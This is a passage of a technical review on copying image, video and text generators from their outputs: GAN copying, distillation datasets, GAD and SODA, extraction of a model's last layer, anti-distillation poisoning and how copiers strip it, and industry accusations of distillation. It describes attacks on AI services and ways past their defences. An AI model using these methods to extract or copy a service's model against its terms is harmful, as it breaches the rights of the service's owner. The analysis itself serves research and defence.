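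The target's discriminator could also help a copier, because it estimates how much more probable a picture is among real photographs than among the generator's outputs. A copier who had it could discard the least realistic pictures before training the copy. Hu and Pang tested this filter on a toy GAN whose outputs should form 25 clusters of points, where it raised the share of points close to a cluster from 94.15% to 95.64%. But owners usually discard the discriminator after training, and an image service doesn't need to release it.

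A copy that can only make the target's faces has limited uses, but it can be a good starting point for another model. Hu and Pang copied StyleGAN, a more advanced GAN trained on more than 3 million photographs, then trained the copy on classroom photographs. The retrained copy had an FID of 16.47, compared with 20.34 for a GAN trained on classrooms from scratch in earlier work.

### Open datasets made from closed generators

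People who copy an image generator now usually start with a model that can already make pictures and fine-tune it, or train it further, on the target's outputs. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists "synthetic data distillation", or training on data that other models generated, among the causes of recent progress in image generation. Several research groups have published datasets for this kind of training.

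In *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) released 45,000 pairs of a prompt and a picture, and 46,000 editing examples, each with a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts and instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o made the pictures. Some prompts combine a random object, background and style, while others are Gemini's descriptions of existing photographs. One passage of the paper says these descriptions were paired with the original photographs, so some of the 45,000 pictures may not come from GPT-4o, although the paper says elsewhere that they all do.

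Chen, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro on the data and called the result Janus-4o. Janus-Pro is an open autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters that generates pictures as sequences of tokens. The fine-tuning used the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss and took six hours on eight graphics processors.

The score rose from 0.76 to 0.80 on GenEval, which checks whether pictures show the requested objects, colours and positions, and from 84.12 to 85.71 on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. In a blind comparison on 52 prompts, Janus-4o won 51.9% of the time, tied 26.9% and lost 21.2%, but only one person judged the pictures.

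Janus-4o also learned to edit pictures, which Janus-Pro could not do. It scored 3.26 on ImgEdit-Bench, while two models that were each trained on at least a million edits both scored 3.17. The three models also had different starting points, so these scores don't prove that GPT-4o's examples are better.

The tables in *ShareGPT-4o-Image* show how much Janus-Pro improved, but they include no scores for GPT-4o, so they don't show how close Janus-4o came to the model it copied. Janus-4o was fine-tuned on only 91,000 examples, so most of its ability comes from Janus-Pro's earlier training.

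The copy can compute probabilities that GPT-4o's service does not return. Janus-4o assigns a probability to each image token, and it can do this even with guidance. At every step, it calculates

guided score = score without prompt + 5 × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

for each possible next token, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the exact probability of the sequence under guided sampling. A guided diffusion model has no such shortcut. The result describes the tokens, not the finished picture.

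Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGPT-4o-Image*, argued that the earlier dataset covered too few kinds of task. They used GPT-4o to make 80,000 examples in 51 categories, including scientific diagrams, text within pictures, and edits that combine several instructions. They fine-tuned four models with different architectures, and all improved. The largest gains were 18% for UniWorld-V1 on ImgEdit-Bench and 13% for Harmon on GenEval. These gains are relative to each model's own earlier score, so they don't measure the remaining distance from GPT-4o either.

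Other datasets are larger. *GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M* (2025) contains on the order of a million GPT-generated image edits. For *Pico-Banana-400K* (2025), one Gemini model wrote the editing instructions, Google's Nano-Banana model edited the pictures, and another Gemini model checked the results. The paper leaves training experiments to future work.

The people who make these datasets name the generator, describe how they collected its outputs and publish the data, whereas a covert copier hides the purpose of the requests and keeps the data private. The training can be identical in both cases, and publishing a dataset does not settle whether the service's terms allow it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, note that OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI prohibit customers from using their services or outputs to develop competing models.

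Public datasets of a generator's outputs also make it harder to control copying by monitoring accounts, because people can train on the datasets without sending the service a request.

### Copying a video model from 200 prompts

In *On-Policy Adversarial Flow Distillation for Autoregressive Video Generation*, Luo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to improve two open video models using the outputs of Seedance 2.0, a closed model from ByteDance. They used only Seedance's public interface, which takes a prompt and returns a finished video.

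The two students, Self-Forcing and Causal-Forcing, generate a video one block at a time. Each block depends on the earlier ones, as in an autoregressive model, and the student produces it by removing noise in a few steps, as in flow matching.

Ordinary fine-tuning works badly for such models. The student learns to continue Seedance's videos, but in use it has to continue its own, which contain small errors it never saw in training. These errors grow from block to block.

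Luo and colleagues therefore trained the students on their own videos. For each prompt, they obtained one video from Seedance and one from the current student. A discriminator D learned to give Seedance's video the higher score by minimizing

−log σ(D(target's video) − D(student's video)), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ).

If the two scores are 2 and 1, for example, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. It approaches zero as the difference grows. The best possible discriminator for this loss gives each video a score equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the target's density to the student's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

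The discriminator provides only one number for a whole video, while the student has to learn a velocity for every noisy version of every block. To bridge this gap, Luo and colleagues convert the score into a weight w between 0 and 1, relative to the student's other recent videos. They then add noise to the student's video and calculate the velocity that would lead back to it. Training changes the student's predicted velocity in proportion to

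(2w − 1) × (velocity towards this video − predicted velocity).

Training moves the student toward videos with a weight of 1 and away from videos with a weight of 0. Videos with a weight of 1/2 have no effect. The method doesn't need the target's score, its latents or the noise behind its videos, but it does need new videos from the student throughout training.

The experiment used 200 prompts about physical actions. The table compares the method with fine-tuning and with a GAN-like method that applies the discriminator to whole videos. The first two columns of scores come from VBench, an automatic test of video quality. The first column averages five scores, one of which measures the amount of movement. The last column comes from VideoPhy-2, a physics benchmark. Higher scores are better.

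| Student | Training | Motion and physics | Amount of movement | Physical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing | none | 68.49 | 91.67 | 4.04 |
| Self-Forcing | fine-tuning | 58.69 | 44.44 | 3.72 |
| Self-Forcing | GAN-like | 83.83 | 61.11 | 4.10 |
| Self-Forcing | new method | 87.55 | 79.17 | 4.20 |
| Causal-Forcing | none | 86.76 | 87.50 | 4.16 |
| Causal-Forcing | fine-tuning | 76.24 | 29.17 | 4.17 |
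| Causal-Forcing | GAN-like | 83.07 | 66.67 | 4.16 |
| Causal-Forcing | new method | 88.52 | 88.89 | 4.24 |

Fine-tuning lowered both students' motion and physics scores by about ten points, mainly because their videos contained much less movement. The new method raised both students' scores, but Self-Forcing's 19-point gain is less impressive because it started with only 9.32 for placing objects correctly relative to each other, while Causal-Forcing started with 74.20. Training brought Self-Forcing up to roughly the level where Causal-Forcing began, and Causal-Forcing gained less than two points.

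Luo and colleagues don't report Seedance's scores, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap the students closed. The 200 prompts also came from VideoPhy-2, the benchmark used for the last column.

The method is sensitive to how fast the discriminator learns. If it learned too slowly, the student learned to get high scores from an outdated discriminator. If it learned too fast, it gave all the student's videos scores close to zero, and the scores no longer distinguished better videos from worse ones. GANs have this second problem when the discriminator becomes nearly perfect.

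Access to the target's probabilities would probably have made the training more efficient. In robot control, *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reached a success rate of 76.6% with a discriminator and recorded outputs, and 81.6% with the target's probabilities. The discriminator method used five times as many practice runs.

### Speech and music

None of these experiments used sound, but the basic method carries over. Someone copying an audio service could convert its output into tokens with an open codec and fine-tune an autoregressive model on them, as Chen, Cai and colleagues did with pictures. Parallel WaveNet's makers had the target's weights, so its results are not evidence of how well this works.

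Someone copying a speech service may also have a narrower aim than someone copying an image service. To imitate one voice reading ordinary text, the copy only has to learn a small part of the target's distribution. Copying a music generator that covers every style and instrument is much more like copying GPT-4o's image generation. A small set of the generator's outputs would mostly help a model that can already make music.

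An owner who cannot prevent copying may be able to prove it with an audio watermark, a faint pattern that a detector can find but listeners do not notice. If a copy learns the pattern, the detector may also find it in the copy's recordings.

A copy can inherit the watermark only if the watermark survives the copier's codec. A codec discards details that listeners hardly notice, which may include the watermark, and the copy can't learn a pattern that is missing from its training tokens. The pattern also has to be regular enough to learn. A mark shared by every recording is a common feature of the training data, but if the mark differs by customer or recording, the copy may learn a blurred mixture that the detector doesn't recognize.

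A copy could be detected even if it reproduced the watermark only occasionally. Suppose a detector gives a false alarm for 1% of unmarked recordings. In 1,000 recordings from an unrelated model, it would find the mark about 10 times, with a standard deviation of about 3. If it finds the mark in 30 of 1,000 recordings from a suspected copy, chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though it finds no mark in the other 97%.

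The false-alarm rate has to be measured on similar synthetic recordings, because a detector tested only on human speech might react to a feature that all speech generators share. Even a clear result would show only that the model learned from marked recordings, which its developer might have collected from the web without knowing their origin.

Wang and colleagues warn that ordinary watermarks in an image generator's outputs may not survive fine-tuning or retraining, and they are unsure whether traces remain detectable after copying.

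### Altering pictures to spoil training

Some defences try to make a service's pictures useless for training by altering the pictures themselves. Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling, by contrast, changes only which pictures different accounts receive.

They exploit the fact that most open image models work on compressed latents. When a copier fine-tunes such a model, the model's encoder first converts every training picture into a latent. A change to the picture that people hardly notice can greatly alter the latent, so the model learns from something quite different from what the copier sees.

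Older tools such as Glaze, Nightshade and PhotoGuard calculate a separate change for each picture. In tests by Wang and colleagues on 1024 × 1024-pixel pictures, each tool needed about two minutes per picture and 33 gigabytes of graphics memory. That delay is acceptable for an artist protecting a portfolio but too long for an image service.

*Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes WaveGuard, a network trained to calculate the change to a picture in one pass. It alters each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 levels and is trained to make the picture's latent resemble that of a fixed black-and-white image. It processes coarse structure and fine detail separately, which helps hide the changes. WaveGuard took 0.025 seconds per 512 × 512 pixel picture, while two methods that optimize each picture separately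 took about 18 and 20 seconds.

Gao and colleagues tested WaveGuard against the copying of artistic styles. The target models were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the works of 28 painters, and the copier fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on each target's outputs. For DreamBooth, a common fine-tuning method, the table gives the style similarity between target and copy and the signal-to-noise ratio of the protected pictures. Lower similarity means better protection, and a higher ratio means less visible change to the pictures.

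| Protection | Style similarity | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | | |
| Mist | 0.460 | 33.1 | 20.4 |
| CosAttack | 0.539 | 30.5 | 17.7 |
| AdvWM | 0.628 | 34.6 | 0.030 |
| WaveGuard | 0.640 | 36.2 | 0.025 |

WaveGuard changed the pictures least but also gave the weakest protection. It is about as fast as AdvWM, and its main advantage over that method is better picture quality.

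RAPID, Wang and colleagues' defence, adds no time to image generation. The owner retrains the decoder that turns the service's latents into pixels, so that it adds the protective changes while making the picture rather than afterwards. The new decoder is as fast as the old one.

Older methods do not transfer well to a decoder. PhotoGuard, for example, moves each picture's latent towards a chosen wrong latent. This is possible when every picture gets its own change, but a single decoder that produces the changes for all pictures can't meet so many separate targets. Wang and colleagues therefore push each latent away from its original value in whatever direction is easiest. In their tests, the mean squared difference between the original and changed latents was about three times as large as with PhotoGuard's objective.

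A large shift in the latent did not always matter, because much of it could disappear when the copier's own decoder turned the latent back into a picture. RAPID therefore also rewards changes of colour in this reconstructed picture. Its training minimizes

a × (visible change) − b × (shift of the latent) − c × (colour change after reconstruction),

where a, b and c are positive weights. The weight a is much larger than the others, to keep the service's pictures close to the originals.

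In the main experiment, the copier collected pictures for 500 prompts and used them to fine-tune SSD, an open image model. The table gives an automatic quality rating for SSD's pictures when the target was PixArt, another open model. Higher ratings are better.

| Subject | SSD before copying | After training on ordinary outputs | After training on protected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 4.63 | 3.10 | 1.59 |
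| Pokémon | 4.62 | 3.68 | 1.45 |
| Human faces | 4.91 | 4.18 | 1.91 |
| Landscapes | 4.51 | 4.32 | 1.74 |

RAPID clearly damaged the copies, whose pictures had stripes and false colours. But training on ordinary outputs also lowered the rating for every subject, so the copier would have had better-looking pictures without copying. The rating measures quality, not resemblance to PixArt, so it does not show how much SSD learned from its target. A stronger test would start with a copy that benefits from the target's outputs and check whether RAPID removes that benefit.

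The damage also depended on how the copier trained. In the main experiment, the copier adjusted only a small set of added weights. When the copier instead fine-tuned all of SSD's weights on animal faces, protection lowered the rating from 3.30 to 2.58, about half as much as before.

### What an adapting copier can undo

Both teams tested copiers who try to clean the pictures before training. Against WaveGuard, cleaning with a diffusion model raised the style similarity from 0.613 to 0.825. Unprotected pictures scored 0.859 in the same test, so the copier recovered about 86% of the similarity the defence had removed. Even ordinary JPEG compression recovered about 60%.

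RAPID was more resistant to cleaning. In the test with animal faces, passing the pictures through another model's encoder and decoder recovered about half of the lost quality rating. A training method designed to tolerate altered data also recovered about half. Simple image processing recovered between a fifth and three quarters, depending on the type. A standard statistical test could not pick out the protected pictures, so a copier could not simply discard them.

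Mixing in pictures from other sources also weakens both defences. When only two of ten training pictures carried WaveGuard's changes, the style similarity was 0.816, close to the 0.844 without protection. With RAPID, the rating was 2.54 when 20% of the pictures were protected and 1.59 when all of them were.

A copier can compare several methods of cleaning the pictures on a small sample before paying for a large collection. The owner has to choose a defence without knowing which method the copier will use, and cannot change pictures that customers have already downloaded. The defence's changes to the pictures may also harm customers who have permission to train on them.

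### How much the target's family mattered

None of these experiments copied a GAN, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model of similar quality under the same conditions, so they do not isolate the effect of the target's family. Hu and Pang's results come closest, although both of their designs are GANs. In their experiments, the copy's design mattered much more than the target's. Switching the copy between SNGAN and Progressive GAN changed its distance from a given target by a factor of 3.6 to 4.4, while switching the target changed the distance for a given copy by a factor of at most 1.4.

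The experiments with newer models also give no sign that a copy needs the same architecture as the original. The examples in *OpenGPT-4o-Image* improved four different kinds of model. Chen, Cai and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's pictures even though they described its architecture as undisclosed. The method for copying Seedance uses no information about how Seedance generates a video.

None of the copiers received probabilities from the target, so whether the target could compute them made no difference to the training. What a copy could compute depended only on its own model family.

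The type of model being copied affects which defences its owner can use. WaveGuard works on finished pictures, so it could be used with any image generator, including a GAN, while RAPID needs a target with a separate decoder. Both rely on the copier using an encoder that their changes can mislead. Models trained directly on pixels have no such encoder, and Wang and colleagues suggest that protecting pictures against copiers who use such models may require a different way of poisoning the data.

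## Copying text generators

Text is the only medium in which the target model can usually compute an almost exact probability for its output, because most language models are autoregressive and customers receive the text of the models' tokens without a decoder in between.

The owner of a text service can return or withhold log-probabilities by changing a setting. The main exception is a model that produces hidden reasoning before it answers, because the probability of its answer is a sum over all possible reasoning traces.

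### Which services return log-probabilities

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, customers can request the log-probability of each token in a reply and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The option covers only tokens that the model generates, so customers can't submit a finished text and get its probability.

For OpenAI's newer models, access depends on reasoning. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide that was current in late November 2026, the company tells customers to remove the log-probability options from their requests unless they switch reasoning off. Two of the models do not allow this:

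| Model | Can customers switch reasoning off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | yes | only without reasoning |
| GPT-6 Sol | yes | only without reasoning |
| GPT-6 Luna | yes | only without reasoning |

OpenAI's *Changelog* entry of 3 September 2026 confirms that GPT-6 Astra does not support log-probabilities. For other models, the rules do not always predict what a customer will get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer with reasoning switched off could get 20 log-probabilities per position from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4 mini.

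Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in 2025. These log-probabilities cover the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). The maximum is 20 alternatives, according to *Vertex AI Gemini logprobs support*, a request by rodrigomalara to add the feature to a programming library.

Newer Gemini models support log-probabilities inconsistently, according to users' complaints on Google's forum. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer reports that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned log-probabilities until the service suddenly began rejecting requests for them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions"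 API (GenerationConfig_2)*, another customer reports finding no setting for them in Google's newer Interactions interface.

Anthropic's interface for Claude had no log-probability option in 2025. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute the probability of every token, whatever its developer's service returns.

Twenty log-probabilities per position give the copier much more information than the text alone. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and the 20 most likely ones have a total probability of 98%. The copier then knows 20 probabilities exactly and knows that the other 199,980 tokens share the remaining 2%. A reply of 500 tokens provides 20 probabilities for each of its 500 positions.

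But the copier can't find out the probability that the target assigns to a reply generated by the copy, which training on the reverse KL requires.

### How log-probabilities exposed a model's last layer

Log-probabilities can also reveal some of a model's parameters. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of some commercial language models from the log-probabilities that the services returned (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

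The last layer turns a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so the scores follow a pattern. For example, if the vector has only two numbers, a and b, and the scores of three tokens are a, b and a + b, then the third score always equals the sum of the other two. Someone who has seen enough lists of scores can notice this and conclude that the scores are computed from only two numbers. The same kind of analysis reveals the width of a real model's last layer and, up to a change of coordinates, its weights.

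With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. The last layer is only a small part of a model, so recovering it would not allow anyone to run a copy.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder, but OpenAI kept log-probabilities and Google introduced them on Vertex AI the following year.

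### Training a copy against a discriminator

A copier who gets only text can simply fine-tune a model on the target's answers. In November 2025, researchers at Microsoft proposed an alternative, Generative Adversarial Distillation or GAD, in which the copy also learns from its own answers. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a discriminator's scores in place of the missing probabilities. The method has five steps:

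1. Collect the target's answers to a large set of prompts. Chi and colleagues collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model, to prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot website.
2. Fine-tune the copy on these answers for one pass through the data. At the same time, train a discriminator, which starts with the copy's weights and has an extra output that gives a whole answer a single score.
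3. Have the copy write eight new answers to each prompt, and score them with the discriminator.
4. Make the answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. For example, if four answers score 3 and four score 1, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the two groups get weights of +1 and −1.
5. Train the discriminator to give the target's answer a higher score than the copy's new answers, and return to step 3. This continues for two more passes through the data.

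The discriminator's loss is the same as in the later experiments on copying Seedance's videos, and the best possible score has the same form. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove this for text. For an answer y, the score is

log P(y) − log Q(y) + a constant that depends only on the prompt,

where P is the target's distribution and Q is the copy's. Suppose the target gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another kind 20%, while the copy does the reverse. The ideal scores are then ln 4 and −ln 4, or 1.39 and −1.39, plus the constant. Subtracting the average score in step 4 removes the constant.

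Training a model with log P(y) − log Q(y) as the reward minimizes the reverse KL divergence. GAD estimates this reward from text alone, and the estimate is more accurate the closer the discriminator is to the ideal one.

Chi and colleagues compared GAD with ordinary fine-tuning, training with each for three passes through the data. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote its own answer, then graded that answer and the model's from 1 to 10. The score is the model's grade as a percentage of the sum of the two grades, so 50 means the model did as well as GPT-4o. The table gives results for new prompts from the chatbot website. Its last three columns give the average over the Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna prompt sets.

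| Copy | Website: before | Website: fine-tuning | Website: GAD | Other prompts: before | Other prompts: fine-tuning | Other prompts: GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
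| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5-Chat (the target) | 51.7 | | | 49.8 | | |

GAD beat fine-tuning by an average of 1.1 points on the website's prompts and 1.6 points on the others. Fine-tuning's average gain on the other prompts was only 0.3 points. People who compared answers from three of the copies also preferred GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every case.

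GAD doesn't need the target and the copy to share a tokenizer, because the discriminator reads whole answers. When Llama models copied an open Qwen model with a different tokenizer, GAD beat fine-tuning in seven of eight tests.

The discriminator had to keep learning. When Chi and colleagues trained it once and then froze it, the copy learned to get high scores without improving. After about 300 steps, its answers reached 1,300 tokens, about four times the length of GPT-5-Chat's. The discriminator and the copy also had to be well matched. Without the discriminator's initial training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen copy scored 49.0 on the website's prompts, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. A discriminator larger than the copy also gave worse results than one of the same size.

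### Better answers are not always closer copies

Chi and colleagues describe their largest copy as comparable to GPT-5-Chat. The test is weak evidence for this, because even before any copying, the largest Qwen model scored only 1.7 points below GPT-5-Chat on the website's prompts and 0.3 points below it on the others. If GPT-4o's answers get a grade of 8, for example, scores of 50.6 and 52.1 correspond to grades of about 8.2 and 8.7.

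A judge's score measures the quality of an answer, not its resemblance to the target's. In some ways, GAD's copies resembled GPT-5-Chat less than the fine-tuned copies did. On the website's prompts, the largest GAD copy wrote 439 tokens per answer, compared with 319 for the fine-tuned copy and 329 for GPT-5-Chat. The fine-tuned copy also shared more short word sequences with the target. Part of GAD's advantage may come from its longer answers, since the judge, GPT-4o, was told to reward detail.

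A small experiment shows the same difference between the methods. The target produced numbers from 0 to 9 with a distribution that had several peaks, and the copy could represent only one peak. Ordinary fine-tuning spread the copy's probability over all the numbers, while GAD concentrated it around some of the target's peaks. These are the usual effects of minimizing forward and reverse KL, respectively. Concentrating on good answers may be an advantage if the goal is a useful assistant, but it loses the rarer answers needed to predict everything the target might write.

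### Two ways to make the method more reliable

GAD's discriminator compares the target's answers only with the copy's latest ones. If the copy stops making a mistake for a while, examples of it disappear from the discriminator's training data, and the discriminator may no longer penalize the mistake when it returns.

Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons and use it for half of the discriminator's training examples. The copy still learns only from new answers. In the example with two kinds of answer, suppose the copy now produces them 20% and 80% of the time, but its answers in the pool are split evenly. The discriminator is trained on the average, 35% and 65%, so the ideal difference between the two scores falls from 2.77 to 2.01. The new value is no longer the right one for minimizing the copy's current reverse KL, but the ideal difference changes less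 from one training step to the next.

Ma and colleagues used the GPT-5-Chat answers that the Microsoft team had published, and they used three different models as judges. The table gives averages over the website's prompts and the three other sets.

| Copy | Judge | Before | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
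| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool raised these averages by 1.0 to 2.0 points and helped in all 24 combinations of copy, judge and set of prompts. In the run for which Ma and colleagues give details, the discriminator did worse than chance once in 748 updates with the pool, compared with six times without it. Plain GAD's results are less impressive than Microsoft's. It beat fine-tuning by 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the copy and the judge. When Qwen3.5 27B judged the Qwen copy, fine-tuning did slightly better than GAD on two of the four sets of prompts.

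Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, removed the discriminator. They objected that GAD is slow and hard to balance, needs memory for a second network, and requires the copy to generate several answers per prompt throughout training.

SODA collects one answer to each prompt from the copy before any training. It then briefly fine-tunes the copy on the target's answers and trains it to prefer the target's answer, y⁺, to its own original one, y⁻. It does this with Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method for training on pairs of better and worse answers, which minimizes

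−log σ(β · [log (Q(y⁺)/Q₀(y⁺)) − log (Q(y⁻)/Q₀(y⁻))]).

Here Q₀ is the copy after the brief fine-tuning, Q is the copy as training continues, β is a positive constant, and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). At the start, Q equals Q₀, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of y⁺ by 5 nats and lowers that of y⁻ by 5 nats, the loss falls to −ln σ(1), or 0.31.

All the probabilities in this formula come from the copy, so the method works with a target that returns only text. However, the copy must be able to compute the probability of a given answer.

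SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 tests, with an average gain of 0.9 points. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen copy on eight H100 graphics processors took about 4 hours with SODA and about 40 with GAD, and SODA used 27% less memory. The quality comparison is less certain than the time and memory comparison, because Chen, Wang and colleagues took GAD's scores from Microsoft's paper instead of judging both sets of answers together. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama copy also outscored GPT-5-Chat on all four sets of prompts, which is further evidence that these scores do not measure closeness to the target.

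The negative examples worked best when they came from the copy itself. The smallest Qwen copy scored 49.2 on the website's prompts when trained with its own answers as negatives, 48.0 with answers from another model family, and 47.7 with deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o mini.

Replacing the copy's original answers with newer ones during training also made the results worse. This seems to contradict GAD, which depends on new answers. The results probably differ because SODA always treats the target's answer as the better one. That is usually true when the other answer is a small model's original one, but less so after training has improved the copy. GAD's discriminator, by contrast, can give two similar answers almost the same score. Chen, Wang and colleagues expect SODA to work less well for copies with about 72 billion parameters or more, because their original answers may already be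 as good as the target's.

None of these experiments included a copy trained with GPT-5-Chat's log-probabilities, so they do not show how much the missing probabilities would have added.

### What companies have accused copiers of collecting

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of violating its terms by using Claude's outputs to improve their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

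| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What Anthropic says it collected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grades for answers, rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, image understanding |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by agents |

All of this is text that Claude wrote. Anthropic doesn't mention log-probabilities.

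According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Written reasoning shows how to reach an answer and provides much more training data than a short answer alone. If a ten-token answer comes with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the copy gets about 200 times as many tokens to learn from. But an explanation written afterwards is not the trace that produced the answer, so a copy trained on such explanations learns a different distribution from that of Claude's hidden reasoning.

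Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that Claude acted as a reward model for reinforcement learning. The copier can request a grade for any text, including the copy's own answers, so grades can guide training in much the same way as a discriminator's score, even though they are not probabilities.

MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to Anthropic. Copying from outputs makes such a switch easy, because the copier doesn't need to know the new model's architecture.

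Also on 23 February, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents AI developers, published a general description of such methods in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It describes copiers who have access only to a model's outputs and lists requests for written reasoning, criticism of reasoning and detailed grading. It also describes a method like GAD, in which a discriminator learns to tell the copy's answers from the target's. The brief contains no evidence about how often anyone outside research has used this method.

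In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting no later than late 2024. They describe collecting the models' reasoning as an advanced technique, and they say that copying is the core of the six companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

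Parts of the agencies' account are hard to reconcile. They allege that DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after the original R1. The dates may be wrong, or the agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Anthropic's announcement includes no reply from the accused companies. In 2025, responding to an earlier suspicion, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model could contain text written by other AI systems. Their reply did not address Claude or Anthropic's later accusations.

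If the accusations are accurate, companies considered it worthwhile to collect text on a very large scale even without probabilities. Probabilities might still have been useful to them, but Claude's interface did not offer any in 2025. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. Anyone can download that model and compute its probabilities, although the agencies do not say whether Moonshot did.

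The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a copy learned. Chi and colleagues collected 200,000 answers for their experiment, more than the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, yet fine-tuning changed the scores by a few points at most.

Withholding log-probabilities wouldn't have prevented any of the copying that Anthropic describes. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that a service subtly alter its replies to suspected copiers, but a customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers. Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling avoids this problem because each account's answers keep the correct distribution.

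### Language models based on diffusion

Some language models do not write from left to right. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, an open model of this kind with 8 billion parameters. Its successor, Ant Group's LLaDA2.0, has up to 100 billion. Inception sells access to its Mercury models, and Google DeepMind demonstrated Gemini Diffusion in 2025.

LLaDA learns to predict randomly hidden tokens in a text from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate a text, it starts with every token hidden and reveals a few at a time.

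A model that reveals tokens one at a time in random order can produce the same text in many ways. Suppose it generates the two tokens of "good morning". If it starts on the left, it gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and then "morning" a probability of 0.5, for a product of 0.30. If it starts on the right, it gives "morning" a probability of 0.25 and then "good" a probability of 0.8, for a product of 0.20. The text's probability is the average of the two products, 0.25.

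A perfect network would give the same result for both orders, but a trained one is only approximately consistent. A thousand tokens have about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, too many to average over exactly, so researchers usually average the logarithms over a random sample of orders or of hidden tokens. In the example, averaging the logarithms over both orders corresponds to a probability of √(0.30 × 0.20), or about 0.245. As with image diffusion models, the average logarithm is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, apart from sampling error.

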